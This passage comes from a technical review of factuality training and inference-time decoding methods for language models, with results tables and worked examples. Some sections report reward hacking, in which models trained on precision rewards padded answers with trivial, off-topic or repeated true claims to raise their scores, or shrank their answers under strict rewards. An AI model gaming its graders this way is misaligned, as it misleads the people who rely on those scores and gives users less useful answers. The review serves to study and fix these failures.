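| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, so the argument for online training depends on detail and win rate. GRPO's answers contained three more supported claims than DPO's and had a much higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. However, Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, from answers of similar length, while the GRPO reward also included relevance. These gains could therefore come from online training, the different training goals, or both.

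Their tests of different rewards help to separate the two. All the trained models in the next table went through SFT and then GRPO.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
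| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, online training had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points above DPO's. Adding the relevance bonus raised it by another 11 points. So roughly a third of GRPO's advantage in win rate came from training online, and the rest came from rewarding relevance, which played no part in choosing the DPO pairs.

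The model trained on precision and detail lost nearly two thirds of its comparisons, even though it had the highest precision of all and 63% more supported claims than the original model. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained many correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. This model would be the best in the table by precision and number of supported claims, the two measures that most factuality studies report.

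A larger detail term made answers worse even with the relevance bonus, as in the invented example. At λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell below 50%. Chen and colleagues chose the model with λ = 0 for their main results, so the detail term did not affect those results.

The win rate also varied around its average of 54.4%. It was 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47% and 53% on the other four sets, which suggests that answers there were about as helpful as before.

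Chen and colleagues print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model's answer names a founder, describes a deadly riot in 1839 and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model's answer drops all three claims but gives the hospital's address and founding date twice each. VeriScore can count near-duplicate claims separately, so some of the added detail may be repetition.

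Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, training for 400 steps on a reduced budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, about a tenth of the published gains. Detail fell from 12.1 to 10.9 supported claims on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on Alpaca Fact. A short run can't refute the original result, but it suggests that improving both precision and detail isn't easy.

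### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues blame reward hacking on partial credit, which lets a model raise its precision by padding an imperfect answer with trivial true claims. Their alternative, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, is

R = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents

R = 0 otherwise

Padding an answer with trivia can't raise this reward, because an answer without contradictions already has the maximum. The checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages saved in advance. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, scoring is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. Unlike VeriScore, it doesn't penalize claims that the documents neither confirm nor contradict, which were common in the VeriScore study.

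The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, on real user prompts. The WildHallucination questions cover people, places and things that users have asked chatbots about. The last column shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
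| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

The binary reward produced the most accurate answers and almost preserved the win rate. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims that disappeared were unsupported.

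The comparison with the continuous reward is less convincing. As described, that baseline has no relevance term, so its poor win rate matches what Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded precision alone, and is weak evidence about their full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues write that they stopped training if a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The continuous baseline lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so they apparently did not apply this rule to it. Stopping earlier might have given that model a better win rate and lower precision.

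Three intermediate designs they tested still made answers less helpful. One turned the share of supported claims into a 0 or 1 with a cutoff at 0.5, another rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the third used a 0 to 10 rating from the checker. They conclude that the reward has to be binary and has to judge the answer as a whole.

An all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short answers, though. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 10 claims gets the reward 60% of the time (0.95^10), and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. The KL penalty keeps the model from writing very short answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its weight to 0.001 in one test, the model's answers became very short and uninformative, and tripling the weight fixed this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without such a collapse,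 so the test presumably involved the smaller Qwen3-4B. Either way, the right weight depends on the model.

Another experiment, run without a KL penalty, raised precision but reduced the number of claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave an answer a reward of 1 only if reference documents supported every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 if it contained little information. After training, Qwen3-4B's precision on LongFact rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7, which implies a loss of about six supported claims per answer. On biographies, precision rose from 28.7% to 75.7% and the number of claims halved, partly because the model refused to answer about 30% of the questions.

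Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a bonus for beating the original model's answer on informativeness, didn't increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second, a bonus for matching the original model's number of claims, lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-answer tests.

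They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. Precision rose slightly, but the share of answers without any error hardly improved. This is direct evidence that partial credit is not the main problem, at least when the rest of the reward stays the same.

The binary reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues use has one clear advantage over the preference pairs in FactTune and FLAME, which gave a model no reason to admit ignorance. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the full reward. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the short questions in PopQA when the prompt allowed it to, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge. The team reports that it also acknowledged uncertainty about particular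 facts in long answers, but doesn't say how often.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Developers can also reward recall by listing in advance what a good answer should cover and scoring each answer against that list.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build such a checklist from the model's own knowledge. The pre-trained model answers each training question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and removes any that are unsupported, duplicate or unimportant. The checklist therefore contains only facts that the model has stated at least once, which should avoid teaching it to guess about unfamiliar ones.

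During training, a checker marks each item on the list as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. With c consistent, d contradicted and m missing items, the main part of the reward is

R = κ · c / (c + d + m) + γ · c / (c + d) + ν · V

V also covers claims that aren't on the checklist. It is the average truthfulness score that a small model, trained on verified claims, gives the answer's claims. The best weights were 1/4 for κ, 1/4 for γ and 1/2 for ν. The full reward adds small terms for general quality, format and length. Training requires no lookups, so scoring an answer takes 2 seconds, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore on the same equipment.

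The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through SFT. Recall@64 is the recall part of F1@K with K = 64, and the win rate is measured against the SFT model.

| Training | FActScore, biographies | LongFact precision | LongFact Recall@64 | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.7% | 76.0% | 0.403 | – |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 0.406 | 29.6% |
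| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 0.652 | 70.3% |
| GRPO, checklist and truthfulness | 55.7% | 78.3% | 0.668 | 79.3% |

Rewarding FActScore alone again gave more precise answers that the judge rated as worse. The checklist reward raised precision, recall and win rate together. But adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward nearly matched its recall and achieved much of its win rate, so the checklist itself added only nine points of win rate and between two and three points of precision.

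The reward needed both the truthfulness score and the checklist terms. In a separate set of runs that started from the pre-trained model, Li and colleagues found that the truthfulness score alone gave the highest LongFact precision (79.3%) but a win rate of only 36.8%. The checklist terms alone gave a win rate of 95.0%, but precision fell slightly, from the starting model's 68.5% to 67.2%. Combining them gave 70.4% precision and a 94.6% win rate. These win rates are inflated because the opponent was a pre-trained model prompted with ten examples. Still, every term in the main reward is continuous, and training on it did not make answers less detailed or lead the judge to prefer them less, so a graded reward can evidently work if it also measures what an answer leaves out.

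The checklist can also come from outside the model. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer to a question should cover, and a third model merges the lists into a rubric of required and optional points. The coverage score C rises to 0.8 as the answer covers the required points. Only a complete set earns credit for optional points, which supply the last 0.2. The reward that gave the best balance was

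R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and W is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

This reward is less harsh than an all-or-nothing one, because an answer with one unsupported sentence still earns credit for coverage. The penalty is still large, though, since such an answer can score at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers none of the points.

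Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama-8B that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their headline averages include tests that supply a document, so the LongFact results, where the models answer from memory, are more relevant here. Each cell gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, the coverage score and the number of factual sentences, averaged over two judges.

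| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17% / 0.25 / 23 | 22% / 0.22 / 26 |
| G only | 33% / 0.27 / 20 | 44% / 0.13 / 15 |
| G, number of supported sentences, W | 25% / 0.30 / 28 | 43% / 0.15 / 17 |
| G, C and W | 22% / 0.33 / 33 | 28% / 0.21 / 19 |
| C only | 10% / 0.39 / 47 | 15% / 0.33 / 38 |

The strict reward cut the second model's coverage by about 40%, but it didn't reduce Qwen's except on tests that supply a document the answer must stay faithful to. The mixed reward prevented most of the second model's loss, but accuracy improved much less. Rewarding coverage alone produced long answers with more errors.

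Wang and colleagues use the third reward in the table, adapted from Chen and colleagues, to argue that counting supported claims is too crude. But the original reward might have done better. Wang and colleagues replaced its continuous precision term with the all-or-nothing G and set λ to 0.1, the value at which Chen and colleagues' model began to lose more comparisons than it won.

Strict factuality rewards also affected tasks that depend little on facts. On creative-writing prompts, rewarding G alone lowered Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the mixed reward raised it to 29.2%. The drop may have occurred because the model learned to avoid doubtful statements and did so in fiction too.

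### Automatic judges on both sides

In all these experiments, language models score the answers during training and again in the final tests. Chen and colleagues used different models for each. They trained with their fast version of VeriScore, which runs on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested with the original version, which uses other models. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance in training, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. This guards against the quirks of one particular model, but both versions of VeriScore share the weaknesses of its method, such as giving credit for repeated or off-topic claims.

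The choice of judge can matter a lot. In 2025, Wang and colleagues got worse results when they trained with Gemini Flash as the judge than with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter. They did not explore the effect further.

Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, calling the cost prohibitive. They cite a cost of $4 per answer, so checking all 183 biographies from each model, original and trained, would have cost about $1,500. Human readers could also have judged whether the extra claims were relevant, since automatic scores are easiest to game by adding irrelevant claims.

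## How do inference-time methods reduce false claims?

Unlike factuality tuning and online reinforcement learning, inference-time methods do not change a model's weights. Some adjust the probability of each next token, or the network's internal activations, while the model writes. Others work on whole answers, comparing several drafts or having the model check its own claims. Unless they add retrieval, these methods give the model no new information, so they can help only where the model has learned a fact but sometimes writes something else.

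### Contrasting early and late layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output step turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same output step to an earlier layer's hidden state gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there.

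Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared these early predictions with the final one. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the name Wole Soyinka and the year 1986 kept changing up to the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, settled in the middle layers. The researchers therefore assumed that later layers add factual knowledge, and their method, DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), favors tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one.

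For each new token, DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In LLaMA-7B the candidates are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half of the network, and validation data decides which half. Each token v then gets the score

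score(v) = log q_final(v) − log q_early(v) if q_final(v) is at least 0.1 times the highest probability in q_final

score(v) = −∞ otherwise

where q_final and q_early are the two layers' predictions. After conversion back to probabilities, each remaining token's probability is proportional to q_final(v) / q_early(v).

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though Seattle is better known. Here it is with invented probabilities for three tokens:

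| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | Passes the filter (0.05 or more) | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | yes | 0.20 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | yes | 0.80 |
| purple | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | no | 0 |

Ordinary decoding would most likely produce "Seattle", while DoLa produces "Olympia". Without the filter, "purple" would get two thirds of the probability, because a tiny probability can easily grow tenfold between layers. The filter also keeps easy words unchanged. If the final layer gives "the" a probability of 0.95, no other token can reach the cutoff of 0.095, so DoLa still produces "the".

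Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation the model learned in training. If the later layers raise the probability of a false answer, subtracting an earlier layer's log-probabilities raises it further. DoLa also made models more likely to repeat sentences, so the team added a repetition penalty.

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa's extra computation slowed generation by only 1% to 8%. But timings in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which compares DoLa with the paper's own method, imply a slowdown of about 33%.

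On TruthfulQA, where answers are short, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA. In the main test with long text, the model had to choose the correct continuation of a paragraph from four options, and DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on Wikipedia passages from 58.6% to 62.2%. Because the model didn't write the continuations itself, this test doesn't measure how many false claims its long answers would contain.

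### Shifting activations in a "truthful" direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) directly changes the numbers inside the network. It acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads.

The first step is to find the heads whose output differs between true and false answers. The team ran the model on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labeled true or false, and recorded every head's output h at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the answer's probability of being true as σ(θ · h), where θ is a list of learned weights. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right on 83.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

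ITI then keeps the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of them, it takes the direction d that leads from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. Whenever the model writes a token, ITI replaces the head's output with

h + α s d

where s is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along d, and α sets the strength of the shift. The team settled on α = 15.

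Since the shift never changes, developers can add it to the model's bias terms in advance, so that running the method adds almost no computation. Strictly speaking, the method then edits the model's weights and is no longer an inference-time method.

ITI assumes that the network represents whether a statement is true even when it writes a false one. Li, Patel and colleagues support this by showing that the probes were 40 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a probe would score 50% by guessing, while the model has to produce an answer from scratch.

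On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, ITI doubled the combined TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The main risk is that too strong a shift makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. On Vicuna, another tuned LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

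TruthfulQA is about common misconceptions, so a direction learned from it may not help with an obscure actress's birth year. Li, Patel and colleagues found small gains on three other question sets, but tested all three in multiple-choice form.

### Did the early gains hold up on long answers?

Tian and colleagues tested both methods on long answers, as baselines for FactTune. For ITI, they trained the probes on claims that FActScore had labeled correct or incorrect. The table shows the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer from their November 2023 preprint, with precision in parentheses. None of these models had gone through factuality tuning.

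| Model and task | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 after SFT, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 (56.8%) | 11.75 / 3.84 (75.4%) | 11.67 / 6.69 (66.9%) |
| Llama-1 after SFT, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 (63.0%) | 8.03 / 5.91 (57.6%) | 8.91 / 5.16 (63.3%) |
| Llama-2 after SFT, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) | 13.41 / 5.84 (69.6%) | 18.50 / 5.75 (76.0%) |
| Llama-2 after SFT, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 (63.5%) | 9.72 / 4.38 (69.0%) | 10.97 / 4.06 (73.0%) |
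| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.03 / 6.41 (74.8%) | 21.00 / 5.19 (80.2%) | – |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.63 / 5.50 (63.6%) | 11.50 / 8.25 (58.2%) | – |

DoLa's results are inconsistent. It made Llama-1's biographies more accurate and its medical answers less accurate, but did the reverse for Llama-2. In Llama-1's medical answers, it removed 2.7 correct claims and 0.4 incorrect ones. In Llama-2-Chat's medical answers, it added more incorrect claims than correct ones.

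Even the 19-point gain on Llama-1's biographies may be too high. In the conference version, which tested biographies of more people, ordinary decoding after SFT reached 69.6%. If that figure is more accurate, DoLa's gain was perhaps six points.

ITI raised precision in all four comparisons, though by only 0.3 points in one. It had an advantage over DoLa because its probes were trained on the same kind of labels that Tian and colleagues used to grade the answers. ITI reduced the number of correct claims in three of the four comparisons, but Llama-2's biographies had about six more.

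Later tests on instruction-tuned models were mostly disappointing. In *Integrative Decoding*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran DoLa on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B. On LongFact, DoLa's precision ranged from 0.5 points below to 0.4 points above that of greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

The test may have been unfair to DoLa, because Cheng and colleagues contrasted the final layer with other upper layers, while Chuang and colleagues had found lower layers better for long text. But Chuang and colleagues had also used upper layers for TruthfulQA, and on that benchmark DoLa changed the six newer models' share of truthful answers by only −1.2 to +0.7 points. The choice of layers therefore can't fully explain DoLa's weak results. Chuang and colleagues' main tests used models without instruction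 tuning, which had more room to improve.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues got somewhat better results with DoLa on Llama-2-chat. The combined TruthfulQA score rose by 2.7 points for the 7B model, 2.5 for the 13B and 7.2 for the 70B. The 7B model's answers became slightly less truthful, but its combined score rose because it declined to answer less often. ITI, which had doubled Alpaca's score, lowered the 7B model's combined score from 55.8 to 52.5 and barely changed the scores of the two larger models.

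These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't establish how well either method would work on 2026 models. Both methods also need access to a model's internal layers, so people who use a commercial model through its public interface can't apply them.

### Choosing or merging drafts by agreement

A developer can instead have the model write several drafts and look for claims that the drafts agree on. FactTune-MC and ACPO use the same signal to build training pairs. The multiple-draft method assumes that the model gets a fact right more often than it repeats any one mistake.

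The simplest version is universal self-consistency, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. It puts all the drafts into one prompt and has the model pick the most consistent one. Atomic self-consistency, from Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), splits the drafts into statements, groups those with similar meanings, and merges the groups that recur often enough into a new answer.

Integrative decoding, the method of Cheng and colleagues, never compares the drafts explicitly. Take a question x and k drafts r_1 to r_k. The method builds k prompts, each containing the question, one draft, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more. The model processes all k prompts in parallel, and at each step the method picks the token y that maximizes

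sum over j = 1 to k of log p(y | x, r_j, x, answer so far)

The chosen token is then added to all k copies, so they all write the same answer.

Suppose two drafts give Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1955 and a third gives 1953, and treat each year as one token. The model might assign 1955 a probability of 0.7 and 1953 a probability of 0.2 when either of the first two drafts is in the prompt, and 0.3 and 0.6 when the third is. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so 1955 scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 and 1953 scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, and the model writes 1955 in the new answer. If two of the three drafts had given 1953, the model would have written that false year instead.

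Cheng and colleagues didn't test atomic self-consistency, but they tested self-endorsement, a related method that checks each claim in a draft against the other drafts. One version returns the draft with the best score, and the other writes a new answer from claims that passed the check. The table shows the range of changes, in points, from greedy decoding across the six models. Recall@128 is the recall component of F1@128. The biographies here are lists of five achievements by a computer scientist, so this test differs from FActScore's.

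| Method | Time per token (greedy = 1) | LongFact precision | LongFact Recall@128 | Correct achievements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | 9 | −2.1 to −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.2 | −0.7 to +5.0 |
| Self-endorsement, best draft | 82 | +0.1 to +2.5 | −2.7 to −0.2 | −1.4 to +10.1 |
| Self-endorsement, new answer | 71 | −2.9 to +1.8 | −23.0 to −12.8 | −1.5 to +13.3 |
| Integrative decoding | 11 | +0.6 to +2.2 | +1.9 to +11.4 | +1.1 to +15.4 |

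Universal self-consistency lowered LongFact precision for all six models. Cheng and colleagues found that the models tended to pick the first draft in the prompt instead of comparing the drafts. Long drafts also fill the prompt quickly, so the team could give the models only four drafts at a time.

Writing a new answer from the claims that the drafts agreed on removed a lot of detail. Llama-3's Recall@128 fell from 70.7 to 47.7, or from roughly 90 supported claims to 61. Two good drafts on a broad topic may include different true facts, and a method that keeps only recurring claims will drop many of them. This is probably less of a problem for narrow questions, where the drafts include the same facts.

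Integrative decoding was the only method in the comparison that improved both precision and recall for every model. In one example, with greedy decoding, three of the five achievements Qwen listed for the computer scientist David Parnas were false. With integrative decoding, all five were correct, and they included information hiding and modular programming, two ideas that recurred in the drafts.

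LongFact precision improved by at most 2.2 points. The 8.5-point gain that the abstract reports for LongFact is in F1@128, and most of it came from recall. Precision was already between 87% and 96% with greedy decoding, which left little room for improvement. On the lists of achievements, where the models made far more errors, Llama-3 improved from 26.6% correct to 42.0%, but Llama-2 improved only from 16.2% to 17.3%.

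Cheng and colleagues measured the times in the table with four drafts and short TruthfulQA questions. They used 16 drafts for integrative decoding on LongFact, so it presumably took longer there than the table shows. More drafts generally helped, and the gains grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of drafts.

### Checking a draft with questions

Chain-of-verification needs only one draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have the model write an answer, list questions that would test its claims, answer them, and revise the draft. In one of their examples, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

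The method relies on a model answering a short, direct question more reliably than it states the same fact in passing. Dhuliawala and colleagues have good evidence for this. When the base model Llama 65B listed people with a given profession from a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of separate questions about those names correctly.

In the "joint" version, the draft stays in the prompt while the model answers the questions, so the model tends to repeat its own errors. The "factored" version asks each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. "Factor+revise" adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the original claim before the final revision.

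The long-answer test used Llama 65B and biographies, scored with an automatic version of FActScore. The counts in the last column are approximate.

| Llama 65B, biographies | Precision | Claims | Supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 / 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 / 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 / 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 / 3.5 |

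Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported claims and only about one in twenty of the supported ones. The factored version removed fewer unsupported claims and lost more supported ones, which suggests that explicit comparison matters. On lists of people, the two-step version, which answers all the questions in one prompt without the draft, was less selective. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but also correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third.

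With one question for each of 17 claims, factor+revise needs at least 37 prompts: one for the draft, one to plan the questions, 17 to answer them, 17 to compare the answers with the draft, and one for the revision. Many of these can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

The questions can be a weak point. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that yes/no questions worked worse than open ones, because models tend to agree with whatever the question states. A question can also miss the claim it is supposed to test. To explain the comparison step, they describe a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845 and a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, which they say the step should detect as an inconsistency. But Texas was an independent republic between those dates, so both are right, and a model that followed this example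 would remove a true claim.

Checking also fails when the model repeats a mistake from the draft in its answer to the question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this concern for specialized fields such as engineering, where the necessary information is detailed and often changes. In the biography test, PerplexityAI, which can search the web, still did better on very rare facts.

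### Do inference-time methods add to one another?

Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested DoLa together with their own method, activation decoding, which also adjusts next-token probabilities. They noticed that a correct answer is often strongly linked to a few words in the prompt. In one of their examples, the word "hyposmia", which means a reduced sense of smell, is linked much more strongly to "smell" than to "hearing".

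To use this, activation decoding applies the output step to the hidden state of each prompt token at a late intermediate layer, such as the 26th of 32. This gives a score for how strongly each prompt token points to a candidate token v. The method turns these scores into shares that add up to one and computes their entropy E(v), which is low when a few prompt tokens account for much of the total. The adjusted probability is

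P_new(v) proportional to P(v) × e^(−λE(v))

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Candidates with a sharp pattern gain probability, and those with a diffuse one lose it. As in DoLa, a filter first removes unlikely tokens.

E(v) depends only on the prompt, so the method can compute it once for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The method ran 23.4% slower than greedy decoding. Its drawback for long answers is that each token gets the same adjustment throughout a biography, whatever the current sentence is about. Chen, Xiong and colleagues tested only short answers.

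The table gives the combined TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers.

| Llama-2-chat | Greedy decoding | DoLa | Activation decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| 70B | 47.1 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |

Combining activation decoding with DoLa beat the better single method only for the 7B model, by 0.6 points. The 70B model improved by 8.1 points with both methods, whereas their separate gains sum to 15.8. On three sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, adding DoLa to activation decoding changed the F1 score by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. Chen, Xiong and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary to some extent, but judging by these results, the methods seem to fix mostly the same answers.

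Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) added little to the gain from a much simpler technique, putting example questions with truthful answers in the prompt. Li, Patel and colleagues found that ITI alone raised LLaMA-7B's combined TruthfulQA score by 13.0 points. The examples alone raised it by 19.0 points, and adding ITI raised it by only 1.9 more.

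## What would show that the two kinds of gain add up rather than overlap?

We know that Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) overlaps with example questions in the prompt only because Li, Patel and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with neither technique, with each one alone, and with both. An experiment on factuality tuning needs the same four conditions:

| | Ordinary decoding | Inference-time method |
|---|---|---|
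| Untuned model | P00 | P01 |
| Factuality-tuned model | P10 | P11 |

Each P is a score, usually factual precision. Medical researchers call this a 2×2 factorial design. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* (White, Szubert and colleagues, 2023) describes trials that randomly assign each patient to drug A, drug B, both or neither. Most of these trials use the design to test two drugs for little more than the cost of testing one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) cites a review of 44 such trials, only 18% of which were run mainly to find out whether the treatments interact.

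The untuned model should be the one that preference training started from, usually the SFT version. If researchers use the pre-trained model instead, the measured gain from factuality tuning will also include the effect of SFT. All four conditions also need the same prompts, checker and sampling temperature.

### Three different claims

Researchers may claim that the combination beats the tuned model, that it beats the better of the two single methods, or that its gain equals the sum of the separate gains. Stacking means that the combination beats the better single method. To test whether the gains add up, one needs the interaction, which Walter and Belo define for medical trials in the same way:

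I = (P11 − P10) − (P01 − P00) = P11 − P10 − P01 + P00

This is the inference-time method's gain on the tuned model minus its gain on the untuned one. A negative value indicates overlap. Here are four invented sets of precision scores:

| Neither | Tuning only | Inference-time method only | Both | Beats the tuned model? | Beats the better single method? | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
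| 60 | 70 | 76 | 74 | yes | no | −12 |
| 60 | 75 | 68 | 78 | yes | yes | −5 |
| 60 | 75 | 68 | 83 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 60 | 75 | 58 | 77 | yes | yes | +4 |

With the scores in the top row, a developer would do better to skip the tuning. In the next row the gains overlap, since the inference-time method adds 8 points to the untuned model and only 3 to the tuned one. The combination is still the best choice if 3 points are worth the extra computation. In the bottom row the method adds only 2 points to the tuned model, but the interaction is positive because the method made the untuned model worse.

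Tian and colleagues found that adding DoLa, which contrasts a network's early and late layers, usually made their factuality-tuned models more accurate. They suggest that the two methods may therefore work through complementary mechanisms, but caution that their test wasn't comprehensive. Beating the tuned model is also weak evidence for this suggestion, since the combination does so in every row of the table.

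### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose 40% of an untuned model's claims are unsupported. Tuning alone cuts this to 20%, the inference-time method alone cuts it to 30%, and the two together cut it to 15%. Precision, the share of claims that are supported, therefore rises by 20 points with tuning, 10 with the inference-time method, and 25 with both. The combined gain is 5 points less than the sum of the separate gains (an interaction of −5), so the gains seem to overlap. But the inference-time method cuts the error rate by a quarter whether or not the model is tuned, so the methods also seem to work independently. Both descriptions are correct because, as Walter and Belo point out, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another.

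Pharmacologists have the same problem with drug combinations. *What is synergy?* describes one of their standards, Bliss independence. If one drug achieves a fraction y1 of the greatest possible effect and another achieves y2, the two together should achieve y1 + y2 − y1·y2 if they act independently. In the example, tuning removes 0.5 of the error rate and the inference-time method removes 0.25, so together they should remove 0.625. That leaves an error rate of 15%, as in the example.

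If the combination scores higher than either method alone, it will still do so after any rescaling that keeps scores in order. Similarly, if an inference-time method helps the untuned model and harms the tuned one, that reversal will remain. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling can remove an interaction only if the effect doesn't change direction.

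### Two steps that use the same score

An idealised derivation shows how much the scale can matter. As *Direct Preference Optimization* shows, the best possible model under the DPO objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose an inference-time step multiplies the tuned model's probabilities by exp(r/γ), using the same score r and a strength set by γ (gamma). The result is

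π_both(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) · exp(r/γ) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(1/β + 1/γ) )

This is what stronger tuning would have produced, with a β equal to 1 / (1/β + 1/γ).

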